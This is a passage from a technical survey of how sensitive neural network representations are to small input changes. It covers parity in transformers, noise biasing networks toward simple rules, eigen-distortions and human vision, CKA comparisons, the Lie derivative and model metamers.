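Suppose an attention head averages n bits, each written as 1 or −1, with equal weights. Flipping one bit changes the average by 2/n, or 0.02 for 100 bits. Parity alternates each time the count of ones rises by one, so to compute it, the later layers must turn this tiny change into the opposite answer at every count. Without layer normalisation, flipping one bit can change the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by n, so a transformer with fixed weights fails once the string is long enough.

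Layer normalisation can overcome this limit, because dividing the activations by a spread close to zero greatly magnifies tiny differences. Researchers have built a transformer by hand that computes parity this way, but training did not produce that solution.

Hahn and Rofin proved how much magnification a sensitive function needs. For a function with average sensitivity s on n bits, the mean squared magnification must be at least about

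s / (C√(n log n)),

where C depends on the size of the weights. For parity, s equals n, so if the weights stay the same size, the required magnification keeps growing with the length of the string. For majority, s grows only as √n, and the formula does not require any such growth.

A network can keep the spread close to zero only if its weights balance precisely. A small random change to the weights usually upsets this balance, and both the magnification and the sensitivity fall sharply. For a wide transformer with outputs of 1 and −1, Hahn and Rofin proved that even a tiny random change alters the output on very long strings by a mean squared amount of at least about s/n. For parity this is 1, which is also the error of a network that outputs 0 for every string. The correct weights therefore lie in an extremely narrow minimum of the training loss, which gradient descent is unlikely to find.

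Their experiments are consistent with this account. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small changes to the weights altered the output. For parity, this effect grew steadily with string length. For majority and for copying the first bit, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew.

Parity becomes much easier if the transformer writes down intermediate results. At step i, it records the parity of the first i bits, which depends only on bit i and the previous result. Each step then has a sensitivity of at most 2, however long the string is. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, the resulting networks stayed stable under small weight changes at lengths of around 300. The difficulty therefore comes from computing parity in a single pass. The proofs cover encoders, in which every token can attend to every other, and they describe the shape of the loss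 rather than how training proceeds.

### A theorem about random transformers

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (June 2026), Kövér, Butoi and colleagues proved a stronger result for transformers with random weights. They counted strings of sensitivity zero, where no single bit flip changes the output. Parity has no such strings, and neither does copying the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the output. Majority has exponentially many, because one flip can change the output only if the string is almost evenly balanced.

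Take a transformer with L layers and D numbers per token. The theorem states that, with probability 1, a random choice of weights gives at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity zero for every sufficiently large length N. Almost no choice of weights can therefore compute parity, or even copy the first bit, at all lengths. The theorem does not rule out majority. This differs from results based on average sensitivity, which do not identify copying the first bit as difficult.

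The result assumes an encoder with ordinary softmax attention and fixed embeddings, whose weights are drawn from a uniform distribution over a bounded set or from certain Gaussian distributions. A correct answer must also clear a fixed margin, so an output that is right but gets ever closer to zero does not count. The result also assumes that layer normalisation omits the usual small constant ε from its denominator. Kövér and colleagues proved that when ε is included, no function with any sensitivity, not even majority, can keep its margin as the strings grow longer.

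"Sufficiently large" can mean long strings. For a model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, the formula gives about N²⁷. The number of strings of length N, 2^N, is smaller than this at most lengths below about 208 bits and larger at every length above that. The guarantee therefore can't start below about 208 bits, and it may start at a much greater length. In the paper's experiments, transformers reliably learned to copy the first bit at moderate lengths, so the theorem has little bearing on ordinary use of such simple rules.

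To address the objection that random transformers may have low sensitivity simply because most Boolean functions do, Kövér and colleagues consider a function that chooses each output at random. Each string has sensitivity zero with probability 2^(−N), and there are 2^N strings, so on average one string has sensitivity zero. The chance of having at least one is about 63%, compared with 100% for a random transformer on long strings. The number of these strings differs more strikingly, since the theorem guarantees a growing number of them for a random transformer.

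The objection also fails because of a symmetry. If we reverse any function's output on every string with an odd number of ones, flipping one bit changes the new output exactly when it didn't change the old one, so the average sensitivity goes from s to N − s. This pairs every function of low sensitivity with one of high sensitivity, so the two are equally common. The bias must come from how transformers turn weights into functions.

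It is less certain that the theorem limits trained transformers. Kövér and colleagues call the excluded functions "provably unlearnable", but their proof is about random weights. Training can converge to sets of weights that random sampling would never hit, such as the exact minima of a loss. Their trained transformers did fail on parity, which is evidence, but not proof, that the limit also applies after training.

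### When noise favours a rule that is too simple

A preference for low sensitivity can lead a network to the wrong rule if its training inputs contain errors. Suppose a rule outputs 1 only if three bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit with probability 0.3 after the rule has produced the label. Even when the noisy string is 111, the chance that the original was also 111 is only 0.7³, or about 34%, so the best prediction is 0 for every string. This constant function has zero sensitivity and is right for seven of the eight clean strings, but it is wrong for 111, the only string for which the rule outputs 1.

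Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Trapped by Simplicity* that, for random functions of many bits, the best predictor from noisy inputs is on average less sensitive than the true function. By their formula, flipping 10% of the bits lowers the best predictor's expected sensitivity per bit from 0.5 to about 0.43, and flipping 30% lowers it to 0.24. Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because the best predictor for each is the true function itself. Transformers learned sparse versions of both from noisy inputs more reliably than LSTMs did. Tests that use only these functions therefore make transformers look better at handling noise than they generally are.

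The researchers also trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that each depended on five to eight bits. The networks came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, with little overfitting, but usually failed to recover the true function, especially when the function that best predicted the noisy data was much less sensitive than the true one. This alone does not show that the transformers' bias caused these failures, because the less sensitive function is also more accurate on the noisy data, so any good learner would tend to find it.

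To separate the two explanations, Peters and colleagues constructed a function for which a much less sensitive alternative was almost equally accurate on noisy strings. Transformers converged on the alternative. When the researchers added a loss term that penalised low sensitivity, some transformers learned the true function, but only within a narrow range of penalty strengths. LSTMs also failed, but because they memorised the training data. The experiment shows that the bias can cause the error, but it used a specially chosen function and independent bit flips at a high rate, so it is unclear how often the same thing happens with errors in ordinary text.

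### Comparing a network with the rule it should learn

Low sensitivity is good evidence that a network has learned a rule only if the rule itself has low sensitivity and the network also performs well on new, clean inputs. For Boolean functions, we can compare the network's sensitivity directly with the rule's. In experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues, transformers that generalised perfectly on sparse rules matched the rule's sensitivity, while LSTMs that had memorised the training data were far more sensitive. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, the transformers were less sensitive than the rule because they had lost a distinction that mattered. Matching the rule's sensitivity doesn't prove that a network has learned it, since different rules can have the same average sensitivity, as copying the first bit and copying the second do.

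The kind of input change matters as much as the amount of sensitivity. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It fitted the training examples by about the 500th pass through the data, but its accuracy on new examples stayed low until about the 9,800th. Its sensitivity to slight noise in the number embeddings began to fall at around the 3,000th. Here, falling sensitivity was an early sign that the network was learning the rule. But replacing either number with a different one from 0 to 112 always changes the correct answer, so a network that had also become insensitive to those replacements would have given wrong answers.

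For photographs or text, nobody can compute how sensitive the correct rule is over all inputs. A practical test is to make some changes that should alter the answer and some that should not, and measure how much the network responds to each kind. A weak response to only the irrelevant changes is evidence that the network has learned the rule, while a weak response to both kinds suggests that its output has lost necessary detail.

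A less sensitive network's hidden layers may still contain detail that its output does not reflect. Hahn et al. (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, found that language tasks with higher sensitivity were harder for simple classifiers, and that within a task, sensitivity predicted which inputs those classifiers would get wrong. They suggest that large pretrained models succeed partly because their representations allow a low-sensitivity decoder to extract the answer. On this account, the final step can have low sensitivity even though the layers that build the representation respond to details of the wording. Determining whether a network has lost a distinction or merely does not use it in its output therefore requires measuring the activations as well.

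## Which small changes does a representation register most and least?

A layer responds most to the small input change that its Jacobian J stretches most, and least to the change that J stretches least. These are the top and bottom eigenvectors of the pullback metric JᵀJ. In an image network, each eigenvector has one number per pixel value, so researchers can add it to a photograph and measure how easily people notice it. This lets them compare the layer directly with human vision.

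### From stretching to detection

How easily an observer can detect a change in the activations depends on how noisy they are, as well as on how far they move. Suppose an observer receives a noisy response r and must decide whether the input was x or x + δ. Fisher information measures how well the best possible observer could do this when δ is small. If p(r | x) is the probability of response r to input x, the Fisher information matrix is

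I(x) = E[∇log p(r | x) ∇log p(r | x)ᵀ],

where the gradients are with respect to x. If the response is h(x) plus Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance Σ, the matrix becomes JᵀΣ⁻¹J. If the noise is also independent between units and has variance 1 in each, Σ is the identity and the Fisher matrix is the pullback metric.

The detectability of a step of length ε along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is ε√λ, so an observer's threshold, the smallest step they can reliably detect, is proportional to 1/√λ. In the earlier layer with a comparing unit and a summing unit, the singular values at x₁ = x₂ are 14.1 and 0.14. An observer would therefore need a step a hundred times larger to notice both inputs rising together than to notice them moving apart. But if the comparing unit were a hundred times noisier than the summing unit, both changes would be equally easy to detect. Most artificial networks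 have no noise of their own, so researchers usually assume equal noise in every unit, and the predictions depend on that assumption.

Power iteration, described earlier, finds the top eigenvector. To find the bottom one, researchers subtract the largest eigenvalue λ₁ from every diagonal entry of the matrix and run power iteration again. The eigenvectors stay the same, but each eigenvalue becomes λᵢ − λ₁, so the one that was smallest now has the largest magnitude. This can be slow. If λ₁ is 100 and the two smallest eigenvalues are 0.1 and 0.2, then after a thousand rounds the unwanted component, measured relative to the wanted one, is still 37% of its starting size. When many eigenvalues are zero, as in any layer with fewer units than the image has pixel values, the procedure finds only one of the directions with eigenvalue zero.

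### Eigen-distortions and human vision

In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) tested such predictions on people. They called the top and bottom eigenvectors eigen-distortions and computed them for six photographs. On each trial, an observer saw a photograph and a distorted copy for one second each and chose the one that looked more distorted. The strength of the distortion varied over 120 trials, and the threshold was the strength at which the observer chose correctly 75% of the time.

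For each model, the researchers divided observers' threshold for detecting the distortion the model predicted to be least noticeable by their threshold for the one it predicted to be most noticeable. They then averaged the logarithm of this ratio over photographs and observers to get the model's score. The ratio is largest when the two distortions are the ones that people find hardest and easiest to see, so a higher score means a closer match to human vision. The score does not use the ratio that the model predicts, so a model can score well even if it is wrong about how much more noticeable one distortion is than the other.

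In tests with ten observers, early layers of VGG16, a network trained to classify images, matched human vision better than later ones. The distortions predicted to be most noticeable were easier for people to see when the predictions came from deeper layers, as they should be. But the distortions predicted to be least noticeable generally became easier to see too, so the deep layers were barely sensitive to changes that people notice. Berardino and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to ignore too much, or that its architecture may be responsible, since the deepest layer they tested had fewer outputs than the image had pixels.

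They then compared models fitted to a database of human ratings of distorted images. One was a four-layer convolutional network with 436,908 parameters, and another was a weighted combination of VGG16's layers. A third, the On-Off model, had 12 parameters and imitated an early stage of the visual system. It filtered the image and then applied gain control, dividing each response by the local brightness and then by the local contrast.

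The three models predicted held-out ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82, but eigen-distortions separated them clearly. With 19 observers, the On-Off model matched human thresholds much better than the other two, and better than any single layer of VGG16. Even a reduced version without contrast gain control, whose correlation with the ratings was only 0.74, matched the thresholds better than the convolutional network. A flexible model can fit the kinds of distortion in a database and still be badly wrong about others. Eigen-distortions are likely to expose such errors because they are the model's most extreme predictions. The test used only six photographs, with two directions per model for each photograph, so it gives little information about the directions in between.

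It is also uncertain whether early layers generally match human vision better than later ones. *MAME* (2025) generated image changes from Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of channels in a layer respond together. It found that the first convolutional layer was less well aligned with human sensitivity than later layers. Gram matrices discard most information about position, so this result and the one for VGG16 may both be correct. Display precision also matters in such experiments, because the rounding in ordinary 8-bit images is often larger than the smallest change people can detect (*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, 2025).

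### Distortions chosen to separate models

Two models can have the same eigen-distortions but differ in their sensitivity to other changes. Suppose that models A and B have the same three singular directions, with singular values 10, 5 and 1 for A and 10, 2 and 1 for B. Their eigen-distortions, the top and bottom directions, are identical, but A is 2.5 times as sensitive as B along the middle one. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed looking for the directions in which the ratio of two models' sensitivities is largest and smallest. In this example, the ratio of A's sensitivity to B's is largest along the middle direction and smallest, at 1, along the other two.

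Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, extended the idea to any number of models. For two distortions u and v, they calculate for each model n

rₙ = log(dₙ(u) / dₙ(v)),

where dₙ(u) is the model's sensitivity to u, the square root of uᵀIₙu. They then search for the u and v that make the variance of rₙ across models as large as possible, and call this pair the principal distortions. Doubling all of a model's activations leaves rₙ unchanged, so the method compares the directions to which models are sensitive rather than their overall sensitivity. It also saves time with human observers. Comparing four models takes eight eigen-distortions, or twelve distortions if each pair of models has its own two, but only two principal distortions.

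Feather and colleagues compared several layers of two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, on 100 photographs. AlexNet was more sensitive to a distortion concentrated in textured or high-contrast areas, and ResNet50 to one concentrated in smooth areas such as plain backgrounds. The difference was larger in late layers than in early ones. It also appeared in three newly trained copies of each network, so it was not an accident of one training run. They also compared a vision transformer with a convolutional network. The distortion that affected the transformer more contained a visible grid that matched the patches the transformer divides an image into.

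The researchers also varied the training. They first added versions of AlexNet and ResNet50 trained on Stylized ImageNet, which keeps the content of each image but changes its texture. The principal distortions still separated the two architectures. The researchers then replaced these versions with adversarially trained ones, which had been trained on images perturbed to cause errors. This time the distortions separated the networks by training method. The standard networks were more sensitive to a pattern resembling noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth patches of colour and shading around edges.

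Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training dramatically changes local sensitivity and that training on stylized images does not. The second conclusion is too strong. The method finds the largest difference within a set of models, so it could miss an effect of stylized training smaller than the difference between architectures.

They did not measure human thresholds. Judging by eye, they thought the full model of early vision and its simplest version, which has no gain control, were closest to human vision. They call this consistent with the earlier experiment, but in that experiment, the versions with more gain control did better. For experiments with human observers, they suggest discarding the models furthest from human sensitivity and then computing new distortions that best separate the rest.

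### Why similarity scores can miss these differences

Researchers more often compare networks with a similarity score such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). *From Layers to Networks* (2026) explains that such scores start from a table of similarities between every pair of inputs in a fixed set. In linear CKA, each similarity is the dot product of the two inputs' activation vectors, after subtracting the average activation vector from each. CKA is then the cosine similarity between the two networks' tables, with each table treated as one long vector.

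The table depends only on the activations at the chosen inputs, while sensitivity depends on how the activations change between those inputs. Suppose one network computes x and another computes x + 0.5 sin(2πx). Their activations are identical at every whole number x, so their CKA on those inputs is exactly 1, but the first has a slope of 1 there and the second a slope of about 4.1. Test photographs are also far apart compared with the small changes that a Jacobian describes, so two image networks can likewise have matching activations on the photographs but different sensitivities.

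CKA can also change when sensitivity does not. Adding a constant vector to the activations for one group of inputs moves that group away from the others and changes the table of similarities. The derivatives stay the same as long as the added vector is constant in a small neighbourhood of each input. The two kinds of measure are still partly related. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) proves that nonlinear versions of CKA can be written in terms of the pullback metric, though they still fail to detect important differences between metrics.

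### Averaging sensitivity over a dataset

The pullback metric differs from one input to the next, so comparing whole networks requires some kind of summary. In May 2026, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani proposed averaging it over a dataset. They choose K input directions, put them in the columns of a matrix P, and compute

G_P = E[(JP)ᵀ(JP)].

This K × K matrix is enough to calculate the average squared response to any random mixture of the chosen directions, if the mixture does not depend on the input. Nothing smaller is enough for all such mixtures.

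To compare two networks with matrices A and B, they use the distance

d = ‖log(A^(−1/2) B A^(−1/2))‖_F / √K

and convert it to a similarity score of e^(−d). If A has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, B has 25 and 1, and both have zeros elsewhere, the distance is log(4)/√2, or 0.98, and the score is 0.375. Identical matrices score 1. A small multiple of the identity, added to each matrix first, prevents directions with zero sensitivity from making the distance infinite.

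Averaging loses some information. A network that responds only to the first direction on half its inputs, and only to the second on the other half, can have the same average as one that responds moderately to both on every input.

As a first check, the researchers trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. They tested whether each of eight layers was most similar to the corresponding layer in another network. Random guessing would pick the corresponding layer 12.5% of the time.

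| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 94.4% |
| Averaged sensitivity, 768 directions in which images vary most | 93.8% |
| Averaged sensitivity, 768 random directions | 85.1% |
| Averaged sensitivity, 16 random directions | 71.7% |

The first two results each have a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so they are effectively equal. Sensitivity therefore identifies a layer about as well as activations do, but only with many well-chosen directions. When the researchers removed differences in overall sensitivity, the 93.8% result fell to 78.1%, so how strongly a layer responds is part of what identifies it.

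The researchers next looked for smooth image warps that distinguish standard networks from adversarially trained ones. All the networks were ResNet-18s, so architecture could not explain the differences. For each image class, the researchers subtracted the second group's average matrix from the first's. The top eigenvector of the result is the warp for which the first group's sensitivity most exceeds the second's, and the bottom eigenvector is the warp for which the second group's most exceeds the first's. For the final test, the researchers used photographs and networks that they had not used to choose the warps.

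When two groups of networks were compared, each network's score was the drop in its classification margin under warps chosen to affect the first group, minus the drop under warps chosen to affect the second. The difference in average score between standard networks and three kinds of adversarially trained network was 0.99, 1.22 and 1.14. All three differences were larger than those from randomly chosen warps, warps that affected both groups, and warps chosen after shuffling the group labels. The scores did not distinguish between two of the adversarial methods, PGD and MART, for which the difference was −0.01.

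These scores measure a change in output, although the researchers chose the warps based on the sensitivity of the last hidden layer. The reported p-value of 0.00098 is the smallest possible with ten splits of the networks, and means only that all ten splits gave results in the same direction. The splits reused the same few networks, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. CKA also separated standard from adversarially trained networks well, so the warps are useful mainly for showing which image changes the two groups respond to differently.

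A test on recordings from mouse visual cortex gives better evidence that sensitivity can add information to CKA. The test used responses to striped patterns to match recordings from the same brain area across different animals. Matching by Fisher information was correct 45.8% of the time, compared with 28.8% for CKA and 16.7% expected from random guessing. Without the noise covariance, the sensitivity measure's accuracy fell to 22.2%. However, CKA was slightly better at matching recordings by depth within one area, at 48.3% against 46.6%.

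### Small perturbations of brain models

Many neuroscientists model the visual brain by passing images through an artificial network and fitting a linear readout from one layer to recorded brain activity. Many networks predict this activity about equally well. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, tested whether such models also respond alike to small changes in an image. They used 14 standard networks and several adversarially trained ones to predict four people's brain scans in regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes.

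Researchers searched for image changes that would shift a model's prediction of brain activity as far as possible. The changes had a Euclidean length of at most 5, which is about 3/255 per pixel value if spread evenly, and a pilot experiment suggested that people could not see them. The standard models' predictions shifted sharply, and in one case the predicted response to a face went from strong to the opposite extreme. Shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect. The adversarially trained models were much more stable, although they predicted brain activity about as accurately as the standard models.

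Changes that strongly affected one standard model had little effect on the others. To check more than one direction, the researchers computed the Jacobian of 50 predicted responses and compared the input directions to which each model was most sensitive. These directions barely overlapped between standard models. The adversarially trained models overlapped more with one another, but they were all versions of ResNet-50, so their shared architecture may be part of the reason. Training several copies of one standard network from different starting weights would help show how much of the disagreement between standard models comes from their design and how much would arise between any two training runs.

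Changes computed from adversarially trained models became meaningful to people when the changes were allowed to be larger. Those meant to raise the face region's predicted response made images look more face-like, and those meant to lower it made images look less face-like. With standard models, tiny changes were enough to produce the same predicted effect, and these looked like noise.

McNeal and Ratan Murty argue that sensitivity is a better criterion than accuracy for choosing brain models, partly because it varies more between them. They recorded no new brain activity, and the effect of these perturbations on the brain regions is unknown, so their experiment shows that the models differ from one another but not that the adversarially trained ones are closer to the brain. They also measured a linear readout of a hidden layer, which may respond quite differently from the layer as a whole.

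### How many directions, and what they are good for

How many directions a network is sensitive to may matter, as well as which ones. As described earlier, Chung and Kim found a correlation of 0.69, across 26 networks, between effective rank and accuracy at matching images by which shape was in which position. The details of the task make this correlation harder to interpret than it looks.

Each trial had a query image, such as a red circle to the left of a green square, and four candidates. The correct candidate had the same shapes in the same positions but in different colours. Two others had the shapes swapped, and the fourth had the same shape on both sides. The researchers counted a trial as correct if the network's representation of the correct candidate had the highest cosine similarity to the query's.

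| Network | Effective rank | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 28.8 | 44.6% |
| VICReg | 28.8 | 43.6% |
| SwAV | 29.9 | 34.0% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | 24.2 | 30.2% |
| MAE (ViT-L/16) | 25.5 | 22.0% |
| MAE (ViT-B/16) | 27.9 | 18.2% |
| ConvNeXt Large | 14.1 | 16.0% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 20.8 | 13.8% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and 21 of the 26 networks did worse than that. CLIP's accuracy of about 13% is far below chance over 500 trials, though the paper describes it as near chance. Something must therefore have made the wrong candidates look more similar to the query than the correct one. Colour may be one cause, because the published procedure does not give the colours of every wrong candidate. Among most of the networks, then, the correlation partly reflects how strongly they were biased toward the wrong candidates, rather than how well they matched shapes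 to positions.

The masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, are clear exceptions. The smaller MAE has nearly the same effective rank as Barlow Twins but less than half its accuracy. Its representations of different images are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities often above 0.97, so the test may miss differences that a trained readout could use. Chung and Kim did not try such readouts, and they say that low accuracy does not mean the information is absent.

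The three most accurate networks are also the only ones with the ResNet-50 architecture. Without them, the correlation in the published data drops from 0.69 to about 0.46. When Chung and Kim measured effective rank on noise images instead of photographs, the correlation was 0.62, but it drops to about 0.06 without these three networks.

The training objective is another possible explanation. Barlow Twins and VICReg both penalise correlations between activations. If a small random change δ in the input has covariance Σ_δ, the resulting change in the representation has covariance approximately JΣ_δJᵀ. Removing correlations between activations therefore pushes the rows of J towards being perpendicular, which tends to spread sensitivity more evenly. But the same objective could improve shape matching in some other way.

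Chung and Kim estimated only 32 singular values per image, so the effective rank can't exceed 32, and untrained networks already averaged about 31. A value of 29 means that sensitivity was spread fairly evenly over the estimated values, not that the network responds to only 29 directions.

Chung and Kim contrast effective rank with global isotropy, which is the share of the variance in a network's representations that lies outside their main direction of variation. Isotropy's correlation with accuracy was only 0.11, but 23 of the 26 networks had an isotropy between 0.89 and 0.94, so there was little variation to correlate with accuracy. Two other results make the contrast more convincing. A measure of how many directions the representations vary in differed much more between networks, yet its correlation with accuracy was 0.10. Pairs of networks with similar representations by CKA were no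 more alike in accuracy than other pairs.

The best evidence that effective rank matters beyond the training objective comes from 13 versions of CLIP, all trained with the same objective. In each of 7,511 trials, a version had to choose between a correct caption for a natural photograph and one with a changed object, attribute or relation. Effective rank again correlated with accuracy at 0.69, and at 0.70 after adjusting for architecture and ImageNet classification accuracy. However, the versions differed in their training data, and the test also depends on how well each one represents text.

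## Which changes leave a representation the same?

A singular value near zero, as along the least noticeable eigen-distortions, is a sign of local invariance. A large change may still alter the representation, as with the saturated comparing unit described earlier.

A unit that computes h = x₁² + x₂² outputs the squared distance of its input from the origin, so rotating the input about the origin leaves h unchanged. At (1, 0) the gradient is (2, 0), so a very small step in x₂ leaves h almost unchanged. But a step of 1 in that direction leads to (1, 1), where h is 2 instead of 1. The direction in which small steps have almost no effect turns as the input moves, so h stays constant only if the input follows a circle around the origin.

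More generally, suppose the input has d coordinates and the Jacobian has r nonzero singular values everywhere near some input. The nearby inputs with the same activations as that input then form a surface of d − r dimensions, which is usually curved. In the example, 2 − 1 = 1, and the surface is the circle. A zero derivative at one isolated point does not guarantee that any nearby input has the same activations. For example, the function x² has a slope of zero at x = 0, but any step away from 0 changes its value.

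### Invariance and equivariance

A representation is equivariant to a transformation if the transformation changes it in a predictable way. In symbols,

h(Tx) = T′h(x) for every input x,

where T transforms the input and T′ is a fixed transformation of the activations. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so shifting an image by a whole number of pixels shifts the activations too, apart from effects at the edges. That is equivariance. Averaging the activations over all positions gives numbers that a shift does not change, which is invariance, but the average no longer contains the object's position.

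Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an early invariance score for single units in 2009. They set a threshold that the unit exceeds on 1% of inputs, transformed the inputs that activate the unit most, and recorded how often the unit stayed above the threshold. The score is this rate divided by 1%. Without this threshold, a unit that is always active would look perfectly invariant while representing nothing.

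A score that measures each unit separately can miss equivariance. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) points out that a network can learn either invariant features or groups of features that transform together. For example, if one unit detects horizontal edges and another detects vertical edges, rotating the image by 90 degrees swaps their activations, so the pair is equivariant even though neither unit is invariant.

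Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, tested for such patterns by adding transformation layers to networks. A simple version of the idea, which *Towards glass-box CNNs* (2021) uses, fits a map M from the activations for x to those for Tx by linear regression. *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* (2015) fits the map in the opposite direction and scores it by

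ρ = E[‖h(x) − Mh(Tx)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(Tx)‖].

The score is 0 for perfect equivariance and 1 for a map that does nothing, so a score of 0.4 means the fitted map M leaves about 40% of the change unexplained. The score is undefined for an invariant layer, where the denominator is zero, so it's best to report how far the representation moved as well. Researchers also need to test M on inputs they did not use to fit it, because for 4,096 activations M has about 17 million entries and can fit a small set of images perfectly.

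### The Lie derivative and aliasing

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how fast equivariance starts to fail as a transformation begins:

𝓛h(x) = d/dt [T′₋ₜ h(Tₜx)] at t = 0.

Tₜ transforms the input by an amount t, such as a shift of t pixels, and T′₋ₜ undoes the shift in the activations. If h is equivariant, the bracket equals h(x) for every t and the derivative is zero. Class probabilities should not change under a shift, so there is nothing to undo, and the Lie derivative is the Jacobian times the rate at which the pixels change during the shift. This is the sensitivity to one input direction. The local equivariance error is the squared length of the Lie derivative, divided by the number of outputs and averaged over inputs.

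The Lie derivative also obeys a chain rule. If a layer f follows h, then

𝓛(f∘h)(x) = 𝓛f(h(x)) + J_f 𝓛h(x).

The total error is therefore the sum of the errors that each layer introduces, after the Jacobians of the later layers have stretched or shrunk them. Gruver and colleagues used this breakdown to trace much of the error to aliasing, a distortion that occurs when a grid is too coarse for the pattern on it.

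Suppose a wave repeats 5 times across an image and a layer keeps 8 evenly spaced samples of it. At those points, the wave has the same values as one that repeats 3 times, an effect called aliasing. If the original wave moves right by a small distance b, the sampled wave moves left by 5b/3. If the original moves right by exactly one sample, or 1/8 of the image's width, the sampled wave moves left by 5/24 of the width. Because the sampled wave repeats every 8/24, this looks the same as moving right by 3/24, which is also one sample. Tests that use only whole-sample shifts therefore miss aliasing.

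Nonlinear functions also cause aliasing, because they create finer patterns than those in their input. Squaring a wave that repeats 3 times gives one that repeats 6 times, but with only 8 samples, that wave looks the same as one that repeats twice. Gruver and colleagues found that much of the error in convolutional networks came from nonlinear functions and from downsampling, which reduces the number of positions. In vision transformers, the largest share came from the first step, which turns the image into patches.

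They then measured the error of 410 image classifiers. More accurate models tended to have lower errors. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks and transformers did not differ significantly in error, even though only convolutional networks have shift equivariance built into their design. Blurring the activations before downsampling reduced the error of a ResNet-50, but larger models, more data and better training methods could reduce it more. For both kinds of network, the error was higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on medical images unlike anything in the training data.

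These results are for class probabilities, so confidence may explain part of the link with accuracy, as in the study by Novak and colleagues. It probably doesn't explain the whole link, since other measures, with shifts of up to 10 pixels, gave similar trends. The paper has much less evidence on hidden layers. In one ResNet-50, the error rose quickly over the early layers and more slowly over later ones, but layers of different types are hard to compare.

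### Several changes at once

Two photographs of the same object often differ in colour, position and sharpness at the same time. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, applied several image changes together and split the variance of each unit's activation a among them. For a change with settings u, the first-order Sobol index is

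S = Var(E[a | u]) / Var(a),

the share of the variance that u explains by itself.

Suppose a = 2u + v + uv, where u is 1 for a mirrored image and −1 otherwise, v is 1 for a greyscale image and −1 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally likely. The variance of a is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Mirroring alone explains 4/6 of it, greyscale alone explains 1/6, and the last 1/6 comes from their interaction. A total Sobol index counts the interaction in full for both changes, giving 5/6 and 2/6. Shapley values, the other measure in the study, divide it equally, giving 4.5/6 and 1.5/6, so the shares add up to 1.

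Kharyuk and colleagues studied three convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. Mirroring photographs barely affected accuracy (AlexNet's fell from 56.3% to 56.2%), but it produced structured patterns of sensitivity in the hidden layers. A network can therefore classify mirrored photographs about as well as the originals without representing them identically. All three networks responded strongly to the loss of colour, and some units in deep layers were still sensitive to particular changes. Each sensitivity index is a share of a unit's variance, so a high index does not mean that the activation changed much. The study found no connection between the units most sensitive to one change and the units that varied most overall.

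### Searching for unknown invariances

Tests with known transformations can find only the invariances researchers thought to look for. To find others, researchers construct metamers, which are inputs that differ from a reference input but produce nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. The term comes from research on colour vision, where it refers to physically different mixtures of light that look identical.

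Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from random noise. They compared the activations A′ that the noise produced with the activations A for a natural image or sound. They then adjusted the noise by gradient descent to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

while the network's weights stayed fixed. After 24,000 steps, they kept the result only if it passed two tests. The activations had to match better than those of a million random pairs of training examples, by three different measures, and the network had to assign the metamer to the same class as the original.

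If two inputs match exactly at one layer, they also match at every later layer computed entirely from that layer, though they may differ at earlier ones. The set of metamers for an input can therefore grow with depth but never shrink.

The researchers used ten image classifiers to make metamers of 400 photographs, and asked people online to sort the metamers into 16 categories, such as bear and chair. Twenty-two people took part in the experiment on five standard networks, and 21 in the one on five networks trained on larger datasets. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell at later layers and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise.

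Two speech networks showed the same pattern. Twenty listeners had to identify which of 793 words was in the middle of a two-second clip, and they did much worse when the clips were metamers from late layers.

Training networks without labels did not make their late-layer metamers recognisable to people, even though the training rewarded similar representations for altered copies of an image. Training on images with altered textures also made no difference. Adversarial training, a defence covered in the next section, made late-layer metamers more recognisable for both images and speech. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this benefit. People still recognised late-layer metamers from adversarially trained networks less well than natural images and sounds.

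Robustness to adversarial perturbations does not seem to explain why some networks have more recognisable metamers than others. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, robustness and metamer recognisability had a correlation of 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. The version designed to reduce aliasing had much more recognisable metamers, mainly at intermediate layers.

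Other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across all the networks and layers, the metamers that other networks recognised were mostly the ones people recognised. This suggests that many invariances are specific to a particular network. Every good classifier has to treat two photographs of the same dog alike, but it can do the task without confusing a dog with one specific pattern of noise.

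### Metamers for several networks

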